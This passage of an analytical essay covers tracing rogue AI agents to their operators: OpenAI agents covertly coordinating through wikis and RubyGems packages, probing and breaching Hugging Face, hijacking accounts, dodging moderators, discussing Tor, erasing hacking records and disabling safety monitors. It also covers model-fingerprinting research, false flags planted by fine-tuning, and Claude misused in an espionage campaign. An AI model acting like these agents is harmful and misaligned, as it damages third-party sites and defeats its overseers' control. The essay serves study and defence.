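The Azure addresses are class evidence, and the class is very large because any company can rent computers there. The employees' visits are more informative. The wiki's role was not yet public, and it is hard to see why people at an AI company would keep returning to a dormant German programming site unless they knew of that role. Agents also could not have faked these visits by writing on the wiki. The visits don't show whether OpenAI was running the agents itself or had traced them to a customer.

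Two people familiar with the matter also told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki did not belong in its report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged the wiki incident, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

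### Volunteers look for more sites

The researchers published their data with the report, which allowed others to search for the same agents elsewhere. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found sites that were not in the report. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki's agents had used. Axios reports that he belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

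In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many had searched for strings of data from the German wiki and found identical strings on other sites from about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Azure addresses.

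The software developer Kenneth DeGraff counted at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim. Most of Swarmchasers' finds were only a handful of posts, and most of the new sites had not been traced to any company.

Some of the traces were on sites that people don't normally think of as message boards. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites as hidden message boards* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry teacher's wiki where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, DeGraff found a public statistics page that recorded tens of thousands of agent visits to a single campus news link. The agents' requests also left their queries about FBI crime data and someone's access key in the log.

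Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. Two groups of agents are unlikely to produce the same long string of odd characters by chance, but they could more easily be working on the same question, because AI companies sometimes test their models on the same sets of questions. A match on Iowa cancer statistics might therefore show only that two groups of agents were taking the same test, not that the same company was running both. Searching the whole web also makes lookalikes more likely, just as the FBI's search of a large fingerprint database turned up Brandon Mayfield's print.

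### Connecting the packages to OpenAI

Wiedermann-Möller was also the first to notice that the agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues then examined those packages and consulted the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, but without seeing the agents' reasoning, they could not say why the agents had chosen this method. They argue from several kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's.

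They ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified them as entirely machine-written. Kitts and colleagues accept that this points to AI agents but not to OpenAI. It is weak evidence even for agents, since by 2026 a human attacker would probably also have used a model to write the code.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, such as "agentoaitestabc123" and a long series beginning "chatoaifetch". Fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address starting with "openaixyz". Chance cannot explain hundreds of such names, though a few may contain the letters by accident. For example, "fooaid503724d" may simply begin with "foo", a common placeholder in programming.

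The report also compares the packages with the messages on DseWiki. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report's finding that the uploaders and the wiki's agents had accessed 49 of the same files. It adds that the agents active in May were after different files from those the wiki's agents wanted, though of a similar kind, mostly British local government data. The 49 shared files therefore seem to come from the later, much smaller uploads, probably those on 18 June, when the wiki was busiest.

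The two groups also used similar methods. The wiki's agents made heavy use of r.jina.ai, a public service that converts web pages into text a language model can easily read, and its address appears in 1,397 packages. The address example.com, which the wiki's agents had used when testing whether they could post, also appears in many packages. This adds very little evidence of a link, because example.com is meant for examples and programmers everywhere use it in tests.

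Storing data in gems is not distinctive either. *RubyGems supply chain attack*, an analysis from the software security company Mend.io, describes 14 gems from June 2026 that held the contents of a password vault, which a malicious browser extension had stolen. The theft looks more like ordinary crime than a research task.

Willison (2026) finds the similarity to the wiki's files and methods more convincing than the names or the machine-written code. The post, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is named after the report.

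OpenAI then confirmed the attribution, saying that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It said its continuing review covered agent activity "during training and evaluation", which suggests that OpenAI, rather than a customer, was running the agents.

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community about its role. Willison thought that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs or found it and said nothing. Reuters later reported evidence for the first explanation, in an article that The Straits Times published as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. If they are right,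 outsiders identified the agents from public packages before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the transcripts.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

Investigators will not always get a confirmation, but the likelihood ratio can give a rough estimate of how strong the case was without one. All the probabilities below are unmeasured assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose 51 organisations, including OpenAI, could have been running the agents, and each is equally likely. The prior odds on OpenAI are then 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. The calculation treats the May and June uploads as a single campaign. It also assumes that OpenAI ran the agents on the wiki, which OpenAI had acknowledged by the day before the RubyGems report came out.

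| Evidence | Probability if it was OpenAI | Probability if it was someone else | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written code | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| "oai" in hundreds of names | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Same retrieval service as on the wiki | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 49 files in common with the wiki | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |

The names get 0.5 in the first column because OpenAI's agents do not always identify themselves. Only about half of the names on the wiki suggested the company. The names get 0.1 in the second column because someone else's packages could have ended up with them in at least two ways. An impostor could have planted them, or another company's agents, running on one of OpenAI's public models, might have named their packages after the model's developer.

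The figure for the shared files is much lower in the second column. Another organisation's agents would have sought 49 of the same files only if the files were very popular or both groups had the same questions.

With the names alone, the posterior odds are 5 × 1/50, or 1 to 10, so the probability that it was OpenAI rises from 2% to only 9%. The files alone raise it to 50%. Multiplying all four ratios gives 1,250, which makes the posterior odds 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

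That last figure is probably too high, because the ratios are not fully independent. Agents with similar questions and restrictions tend to choose the same tools, so once investigators know about the shared files, the shared retrieval service adds less evidence. If it adds none, its ratio falls to 1 and the final probability falls to 86%.

The result depends most on the 0.01 for the shared files. If AI companies share test questions often enough to raise that figure to 0.1, the final probability is about 71%, even with all four pieces of evidence counted in full. An investigator who wanted to improve the estimate should therefore find out where the questions came from before collecting more names.

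### Could someone have planted the names?

Anyone, including a rival, a criminal or a prankster, could have put "oai" in a package name, much as the Olympic Destroyer hackers copied a header from North Korean malware.

Hundreds of names do not overcome this objection any better than one would, because a program can generate them all in a few seconds, so an impostor who plants one can plant hundreds. If one in ten of the other possible sources would have planted the letters, the probability of seeing them if the source was someone else is at least 0.1. The probability of seeing them if it was OpenAI is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many packages have the letters in their names.

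The overlap with the wiki is much harder to plant, because an impostor would have had to know which files OpenAI's agents were looking for and how they were fetching them. The flood of packages came on 11 and 12 May, and the agents did not start posting links on DseWiki until 24 May, so nobody could have copied their methods from there. On 18 June an impostor could have copied the wiki's list of files, but would have had to discover the wiki two months before the Nightingale researchers did, recognise whose agents were using it, and then use the discovery to publish 83 packages that blamed nobody explicitly.

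It would also have been a strange way to frame a company. People who plant false evidence normally want investigators to find it, but nobody publicly accused the company for four months, even though an impostor could have tipped off a journalist at any time.

The more likely source of error was another company running agents on an OpenAI model, because this requires no deception. Agents sometimes name things after the company that trained them, just as a customer's test account might be called "google-test". Investigators could then correctly identify the model's developer from the names but be wrong about who was operating the agents. The shared files are also evidence against this explanation, since a customer would have little reason to ask its agents the same questions that OpenAI was asking its own.

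### The probing of Hugging Face on 13 May

Wiedermann-Möller later found signs that the agents had tested Hugging Face's defences two months before they broke in. He told Reuters that by 13 May the agents had taken over two users' accounts and were submitting oddly formatted files through them. He and others who looked at the evidence thought the agents were trying to map the network or find a way in, but found nothing to show that they had succeeded.

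To attribute this, he needed people who knew how OpenAI's agents behaved. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said that the hijacking of accounts and the probing afterwards matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Von Arx agreed with the attribution.

The agreement of two experts is some evidence, but both were reviewing a conclusion that Wiedermann-Möller had already reached. The FBI examiners who confirmed the mistaken identification of Mayfield were also reviewing an existing conclusion. Without tests like those that fingerprint examiners have since taken, nobody can estimate how reliable a judgement like Hegel's is.

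In this case OpenAI's response did more to settle the matter. The company did not deny that the agents were its own. A spokesperson said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Möller had flagged. OpenAI's August report had mentioned the theft of a user's credential to reach a biology-related file. The researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further than that, so the disagreement was about how much OpenAI had disclosed.

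Outsiders could study the July attack on Hugging Face partly because the agents had stored tools and stolen material in public Hugging Face repositories. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, obtained data from these repositories, so it didn't have to rely only on the logs that OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to describe. Like the Bitcoin ledger, this material was open to anyone, but unlike the ledger, it could be deleted by the repository's owner or the site.

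### Agents that disguise themselves

The outsiders' successes may make agents seem easier to identify than they are. Volunteers searched for odd names, repeated phrases and questions they had already seen on the German wiki. This method finds agents that behave like the ones on the wiki, but it would probably miss an agent that chose a dull username, wrote nothing memorable and deleted its files.

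An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose outsiders discover half of the incidents in which agents identify themselves, but only 1% of those in which agents disguise themselves. Suppose also that they know of 20 incidents, 18 with undisguised agents and 2 with disguised ones. The 18 would imply about 36 incidents in total (18 ÷ 0.5), and the 2 would imply about 200 (2 ÷ 0.01). Disguised agents would then be responsible for about 85% of all incidents but only 10% of the known ones.

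The real proportions are unknown, but agents have sometimes tried to hide. Agents on DseWiki discussed how to avoid detection and how to use Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, an October report by the company Asymmetric Security found that agents linked to OpenAI had erased records of their hacking or made them inaccessible.

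On the other hand, the wiki's agents did little to hide which company they came from. They tried to avoid the moderator and OpenAI's restrictions while signing their messages with OpenAI's name. Agents like these may be common now. If so, outsiders are missing fewer incidents than the invented example implies. It would be unwise to rely on this continuing, especially now that the published reports describe exactly which habits gave the agents away.

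OpenAI's own review gives a better idea of how much the outsiders missed, because the company can search its logs for agents that never left a name in public. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its models might have affected them. Von Arx's group had counted 23 new sites about two weeks earlier. The figures are not directly comparable, because one organisation can run several sites (a retired developer in Austria hosts six of the affected wikis) and OpenAI's total includes incidents that left no public trace. Still, the gap suggests that public traces revealed only a minority of the cases.

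Site owners can search their private logs for agents, but they need a reason to search and some idea of what to look for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* reports that Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, began its investigation after reading about the other incidents. On 5 October, Wikimedia announced that OpenAI's agents had made test edits on its wikis and tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool. The agents had also sent so many requests that they may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

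Wikimedia found no sign that the agents had compromised data or used its sites to coordinate. But Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, was concerned about how much effort it had taken to investigate and attribute their activity. She argued that AI companies should at least make their systems easy for website owners to identify. That would have saved Wikimedia a lot of work, provided that the agents kept their company's label.

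## Recognising an AI model by its output and its methods

An AI agent that stops identifying its company still has to write things, such as wiki posts, programs or commands. AI models have writing habits, as people do, and researchers have trained software to identify models by these habits. The software is usually right when the author is one of a few models it was trained to recognise. It is much less accurate when the author is some other model, and investigators can seldom rule that out.

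### How software tells models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same requests to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They collected 11,000 answers from each model and used 10,000 from each to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. On the remaining 1,000 answers from each model, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

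To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers removed information from the answers and retrained it. With the punctuation gone and the words in random order, it was still right 88.9% of the time. When they shuffled the letters as well, accuracy fell to 39.1%. Most of the signal therefore comes from word choice. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "according to the text". Claude also used "the" and "and" less often than the other models, a difference few readers would notice. Layout also helps, since the classifier was right 73.1% of the time when the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only the headings, lists and bold type.

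Code gives an author less freedom than prose, but models still have recognisable habits when writing it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models each write 4,000 programs in C. Their best classifier was right 95.4% of the time when choosing among models from five companies. It also told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, with 97.6% accuracy.

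Comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers, were the most useful clue. Removing them lowered one classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%. An intruder doesn't need to write comments, although one of the agents on RubyGems left a comment calling its own package malicious.

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, then studied JavaScript in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. They collected 50,000 programs from 20 models, each of which had written ten solutions to each of 250 tasks. They also ran the programs through software that disguises code, for example by replacing meaningful names with short ones. The table gives the accuracy of their own classifier, in per cent.

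| Version of the programs | 5 OpenAI models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 93.6 | 86.0 |
| Names shortened | 90.0 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| Scrambled, then partly restored | 89.9 | 89.8 | 79.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the original programs, 94.6% for ten models and 88.5% for twenty.)

Shortening the names lowered accuracy by only a few points, so the classifier must have relied partly on how the programs were organised. Tihanyi and colleagues found that two programs by the same model tended to pass data around in similar ways. To check that the classifier's accuracy did not depend on the original 250 tasks, they also tested it on 500 programs written for new ones, and accuracy fell by only one or two points.

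If the mistakes in the five-model test of chat answers were spread evenly, the classifier would label 97.1% of Claude's answers "Claude", along with about 0.7% of any other model's answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 134. The ratio for a fingerprint examiner's match is roughly 300, so a single paragraph of chat text looks like surprisingly good evidence.

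### Paraphrasing and further training

Someone who wants to hide which model wrote a text can ask another model to rewrite it. Sun and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rewrite models' answers. Accuracy in identifying the original model was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising each answer in one paragraph. The models evidently differ in content as well as wording.

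However, the researchers trained each classifier on text that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in the same way. An investigator would not normally know whether or how someone had rewritten a text, so these figures are probably too optimistic for real cases.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can make models even harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two models from different companies, Llama and Gemma, on the same collection of ChatGPT's conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would have given 50%.

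They also fine-tuned one copy of a third model, Qwen, on answers written by Llama and another on answers written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A fine-tuned model seems to pick up the habits of whichever model wrote its training examples.

Anyone with open weights could use this to plant a false flag, by training a model on a rival's output until it wrote like the rival's model. This would take more work than pasting a header into a file, as the Olympic Destroyer hackers did, but the forger would only have to do it once. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier against deliberate imitation. Bisztray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which deliberate edits to code misled two leading classifiers for identifying human programmers in 99% of attempts.

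### When the real author is not on the list

All the accuracies so far come from closed-set tests, in which the author is always one of the models the classifier knows. The classifier has to pick one of those models, so it would name the wrong one if a different model had written the text.

A classifier can attribute text to the wrong AI model if it wasn't trained on the model that wrote it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4, but not Grok. When they gave it Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them "ChatGPT".

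Suppose this classifier returns the verdict "ChatGPT" and an investigator wants to know whether ChatGPT or Grok wrote the text. The probability of that verdict is 0.828 if Grok wrote it, and at most 1 if ChatGPT did. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.828, or about 1.2, so the verdict is almost useless for telling the two apart. The ratio of 134 applied only because the classifier had been trained to recognise all the candidates.

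A large sample would help a little. The classifier would label about 830 out of 1,000 Grok answers "ChatGPT". If the investigator knew that it normally recognised about 970 out of 1,000 genuine ChatGPT answers, the shortfall would suggest a different author. The investigator still would not know which one, and the shortfall might only mean that the requests were of an unfamiliar kind.

This is a practical problem. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so no outsider could have trained a classifier to recognise it, and a classifier would have named some other model. It might have picked one of OpenAI's public models, since Tihanyi and colleagues found that most errors within the GPT family were between closely related models. That would have pointed to the right developer but also suggested that a customer was responsible.

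One remedy is to give the classifier an extra "unknown" category. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), which deals with images, notes that this prevents some overconfident mistakes but that such methods still focus on known generators.

Another method is to test one suspect model at a time. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that calculates how probable each program in a collection would be if a particular model had written it, and then judges whether most of the collection came from that model. The investigator does not need a complete list of suspects, but does need the suspect model's probabilities. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, but usually only the vendor can for a closed one.

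Researchers were still working on the problem in the autumn of 2026. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, propose a method meant to recognise future versions of a model family as well as those it was trained on. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) collects long texts by five recent models in six languages, so that researchers can check whether a classifier trained on one language works in another. Most of the high accuracies above were measured on models released in 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for the latest ones.

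### Putting questions to the model

An investigator who can query a model can ask it questions chosen to identify it, rather than relying on text it has already written. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses questions that different models tend to answer differently. With as few as eight of them, its program identified which of 42 model versions an application used with over 95% accuracy. It worked even when the application's developer had given the model hidden instructions. *AdaptPrint* (2026) uses questions that resemble ordinary requests for advice, presumably so that the service being tested will not recognise them.

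This method works well for checking which model a company uses in its product. It is less useful after an intrusion, because the agent has usually gone and cannot answer questions. But the agents on DseWiki read and answered each other's posts for weeks, so someone who had noticed them could have posted a few test questions.

A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If the developer later suspects that somebody else's service runs on the stolen weights, it can check by asking the question. The evidence is mixed on whether the secret answer survives if the thief fine-tunes the model. *DNF* (2026) and *KinGuard* (2026) each tested earlier methods and proposed a new one. Both found that fine-tuning completely erased the secret answers implanted by one of the earlier methods. Their results differ for another, which still worked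 every time in *DNF*'s tests but was unreliable in *KinGuard*'s.

### A proof that attribution can fail

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that attribution is difficult for a more fundamental reason than any weakness in today's classifiers. They start from identification in the limit, a theory that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

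In Gold's theory, a learner tries to work out which language some examples come from. The examples arrive one at a time, forever, and everything in the language eventually appears. The learner guesses after each example, and succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes.

A simple example shows how this can be impossible. In it, every model can write only the letter x. Model 1 can write "x", Model 2 can write "x" and "xx", Model 3 can write those and "xxx", and so on without end. Another model, the unlimited one, can write a row of any length.

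An investigator who has seen "x", "xx" and "xxx" could guess Model 3, the smallest model that fits. If she always guesses this way, she will eventually be right about any of the numbered models. But if the source is the unlimited model, longer rows will keep arriving and she will keep changing her guess for ever. To avoid this, she could settle on the unlimited model at some point. But if the source is Model 50 and she has already seen all fifty of its rows, no later output can reveal her mistake. Gold proved that no rule for guessing works in every case.

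Cebrian and colleagues assume that AI models overlap in a similar way. They suppose that, for any finite collection of outputs an investigator might hold, somebody could fine-tune a model to produce exactly those outputs and no others. The original model then corresponds to the unlimited one, and the fine-tuned versions to the numbered ones.

Taken literally, the assumption is unrealistic. A language model gives some probability to a huge range of possible texts, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities but normally leaves most of them above zero. Real models differ mainly in how often they produce a given text, so the paper also considers models defined by their probabilities. The table shows when an investigator is guaranteed to succeed under Gold's rules.

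| Number of candidate models | Models differ in what they can write | Models differ in how often they write it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Limited | Guaranteed | No guarantee |

The bottom right-hand case is their new result, and they prove it with only two models. Both can write a row of x's of any length, but Model A writes an even number of them half the time and Model B only a sixth of the time. Gold's rules let an opponent choose the order of the examples, so the opponent can show "x", then "xx", then "xxx" and so on, whichever model is the source. The investigator therefore never learns how often the source writes a row of any given length.

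If the investigator sees a random sample instead, the two models are easy to tell apart. With the probabilities in the proof, any row of even length is 3 times as probable under Model A as under Model B, and any row of odd length is 0.6 times as probable. A typical sample of 20 rows from Model A would contain ten of each:

likelihood ratio = 3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 357

Twenty short outputs would therefore give strong evidence for Model A. Cebrian and colleagues accept that random samples would reveal the difference.

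The theorem is therefore compatible with a classifier that is right 97% of the time. The classifier chose among five known models using ordinary samples of their writing, and its designers accepted a 3% error rate. The theorem concerns whether an investigator can be certain of reaching the right answer when the candidates are unlimited or an opponent controls the evidence. The paper's summary describes attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data", which goes further than the proof. The proof allows unlimited data but assumes that someone has arranged them to be as unhelpful as possible.

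Real cases fall in between. The agents on RubyGems do not seem to have chosen their packages to mislead anyone, so an investigator could reasonably treat the packages as a sample of how the model writes. A careful intruder who left only three short commands would be much closer to Gold's opponent.

The paper's second argument is that there are too many suspects. By January 2025 its data listed 359 language models and 112 datasets. If people could fine-tune each open model on any one of those datasets, there would be more than 30,000 possible variants, and the number has been doubling about every six months. Many of these variants may not exist, though, and investigators could also set aside models too weak to carry out the intrusion.

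Cebrian and colleagues also estimate the computing needed to check a text against every known model. Checking everything that Americans generate in a year would take one of the world's fastest supercomputers about 200 years. But by the same optimistic method, checking one text of 100,000 tokens would take the same machine about 1.3 seconds. In a single serious case, investigators would therefore have more trouble getting access to closed models and finding out about private ones than getting enough computing power.

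### One model imitating five hacking groups

Analysts recognise human hackers more by the methods a group habitually uses, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), than by their prose. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of these methods and profiles of known groups, called ATT&CK, which an AI model can also read.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could copy several advanced persistent threats (APTs), the security industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five groups in turn, including Lazarus, which attacked Sony, and APT44, the Russian unit that prosecutors blamed for Olympic Destroyer. Each version attacked two test networks, one modelled on a company and one on a pair of organisations in a military exercise. Another AI agent defended the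 network and had half an hour to prepare. Each attack was run against two different defending models, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

The attackers succeeded in all ten runs on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. They failed in all ten on the military network, which had much stronger barriers between its parts. For the successful runs, the researchers counted how many of the observed techniques were in the official profile of the group the model was imitating.

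| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The five versions also had a lot in common. They began the same way in every run and differed only in the later stages of an attack. In eight of the ten successful runs, the attackers took over a security tool the defenders were using and gave commands through it. None of the five profiles included this tactic, and nobody had told the model to use it.

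Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model can now pass for a state hacking group. They say this fundamentally undermines attribution by tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and their paper's title calls it a collapse.

### Whether attribution by TTPs has collapsed

The experiment included no human analysts, so it did not test whether the imitations would fool one. The researchers infer that they would from the match with the published profiles. But they also built the model's instructions from those profiles, so the percentages mainly show how well the model followed a list. A second source of bias is possible in the classification of the techniques, which a language model did first and a human then checked. If either had been given the name of the imitated group, that may have biased them towards finding its methods, as the later FBI examiners were inclined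 to see Mayfield's print.

The percentages also compare each imitation only with the group it was meant to imitate, but an analyst would need to know how well the same techniques fitted the other groups. If 55% of the techniques in the Lazarus runs were in the Lazarus profile but 60% were in APT28's, an analyst using the catalogue would not have attributed the runs to North Korea.

The imitations were also incomplete. The agents used at most about a third of the techniques in their assigned profile that were possible on the test networks. None tried to remove forensic evidence or used custom malware. Custom malware was central to the Sony investigation, but a model that has read only a public catalogue cannot reproduce malware code it has never seen.

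The paper claims that the imitations were close enough to be mistaken for the real groups, but also that a defender could not tell the five apart, "not because the emulation is too good, but because it is too generic". These claims are in some tension. If the second is right, an analyst might recognise one of these attacks as the work of an AI agent and blame no state.

It is hard to know whether taking over the security tool is a habit that could identify this model, because all ten successful runs took place on the same network, with the same weakness available each time. A human intruder or a different model might have done the same. The researchers used only one attacking model, and they acknowledge that the shared behaviour may be peculiar to it or to the software that ran it, but they got similar results for two of the five groups using different software and another network.

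Most of the lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI for cybersecurity. The attacking agents ran on its software, and one of the two defending models was its own. The company that provided the test networks also has an author on the paper. The paper declares no competing interests, but companies in this business benefit if customers believe that AI attackers are formidable. This does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want to see them independently replicated.

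A better test would resemble those that fingerprint examiners have taken. Researchers could give analysts records of real intrusions and of imitations, without saying which were which, and count how often the analysts named the right group in each.

Even without such a test, the experiment is good reason to trust TTPs less. Suppose a certain set of methods appears in 60% of one group's intrusions and 2% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 30, so prior odds of 1 to 10 that the group was responsible become posterior odds of 3 to 1. If easy imitation raises the 2% to 10%, the ratio falls to 6 and the posterior odds to 6 to 10, so the group is probably not responsible. The methods still count as evidence against the group, but analysts need more evidence of other kinds before they accuse it.

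Real hacking groups may also become more alike. Balassone and colleagues cite a finding by Google's threat intelligence team that hackers, including some linked to APT28, have used malware that calls on a language model while it runs. If several groups rely on the same few models, some of the behaviour analysts see will come from the model rather than the group.

### What all copies of a model share

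Even a perfect classifier could identify only the model, not which copy of it acted. Every copy has the same writing habits and methods, so these are class evidence at best.

Copies of an AI model are even harder to tell apart than identical twins, whose genomes may differ by a few small mutations. The copies have exactly the same weights, so measuring the weights more carefully would not distinguish them.

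Copies of a model can run with different settings, but these leave little trace in the output. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to try to tell apart answers that one model had written under different rules for choosing its next word. For the easiest pair of rules, it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copies also receive different instructions and tasks, which can affect their output much more. An odd username or research question may connect an agent to a particular project, as it did on the German wiki, but another copy with the same instructions could produce the same username or question.

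Class evidence can still connect two incidents. Hugging Face has a long record of what the agents did in July, and most of those agents ran on the same unreleased model. If a similar record appeared elsewhere, investigators might be able to show that the same model was probably involved, even without knowing its name. Police link crimes this way when an unknown person's DNA appears at two scenes.

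The usefulness of recognising a model also depends on who has the weights. Identifying OpenAI's research model would have come close to identifying the operator, because OpenAI had not released it to anyone else. But only OpenAI could have supplied labelled samples of the model's writing for comparison. Samples from a public model are easy to get, but investigators then need the vendor's records to find out which account was using it.

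## Tracing an agent to a vendor's account

An investigation sometimes starts with the vendor's records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that the users were spying on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes what it found.

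### An espionage campaign in the account logs

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. Its human operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

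This deception delayed detection, but according to Anthropic's full report, the sustained attack eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the accounts sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could do by hand. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.) The victims could not have seen this pattern, because each could observe only its own network.

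Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. It could end Claude's part in the campaign without knowing anyone's name, though a ban doesn't prevent people from opening new accounts or moving to another company's model.

Anthropic also attributed the campaign to an organisation, which is much harder. In the short account on its website, it says with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The full report makes the same attribution but gives no confidence level, and neither document sets out the evidence.

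Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of the evidence for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the interests of the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein had other evidence that he could not disclose.

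The working hours are weak class evidence. Several other countries share China's time zone, and anyone who wanted to look Chinese could keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure might be much stronger evidence, as it was in the Olympic Destroyer case, but outsiders cannot check it. The group also relied mainly on publicly available security tools, so it probably used little custom code of the kind that connected the attacks on Sony and the banks.

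Security researchers complained about how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details, such as internet addresses, that other defenders need to look for the same intruder. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that it lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories that had agreements with it. This would help those organisations, but everyone else has to take the attribution on trust. Sceptics made the same complaint about the FBI's first statement on Sony.

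Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they had private ones and were likely to be caught. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. A simpler reading is that the choice of Claude is slight evidence against Anthropic's attribution, unless Claude was so much better than the alternatives that the group accepted the risk.

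So Anthropic could be nearly certain which accounts were involved. It made a confident claim about the organisation that could not be checked, and it named no individuals. It has continued to track misuse in this way, and a report it published in September 2026 covers dozens of groups with similar labels.

A vendor can trace an agent to an account only if it notices something wrong, and it sees only its own part of an operation. A lone hacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so neither company's logs would have contained everything. A victim that notices the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, has plenty of evidence of what the agents did but no account to connect it to.

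### How a canary links the two sets of records

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) proposes a way to connect a victim's evidence to a vendor's records. An agent that runs on a vendor's model has to send the model some version of what it reads, and the vendor can log it. If investigators control something the agent reads, they can put distinctive content there, called a canary, and ask vendors to search their logs for it.

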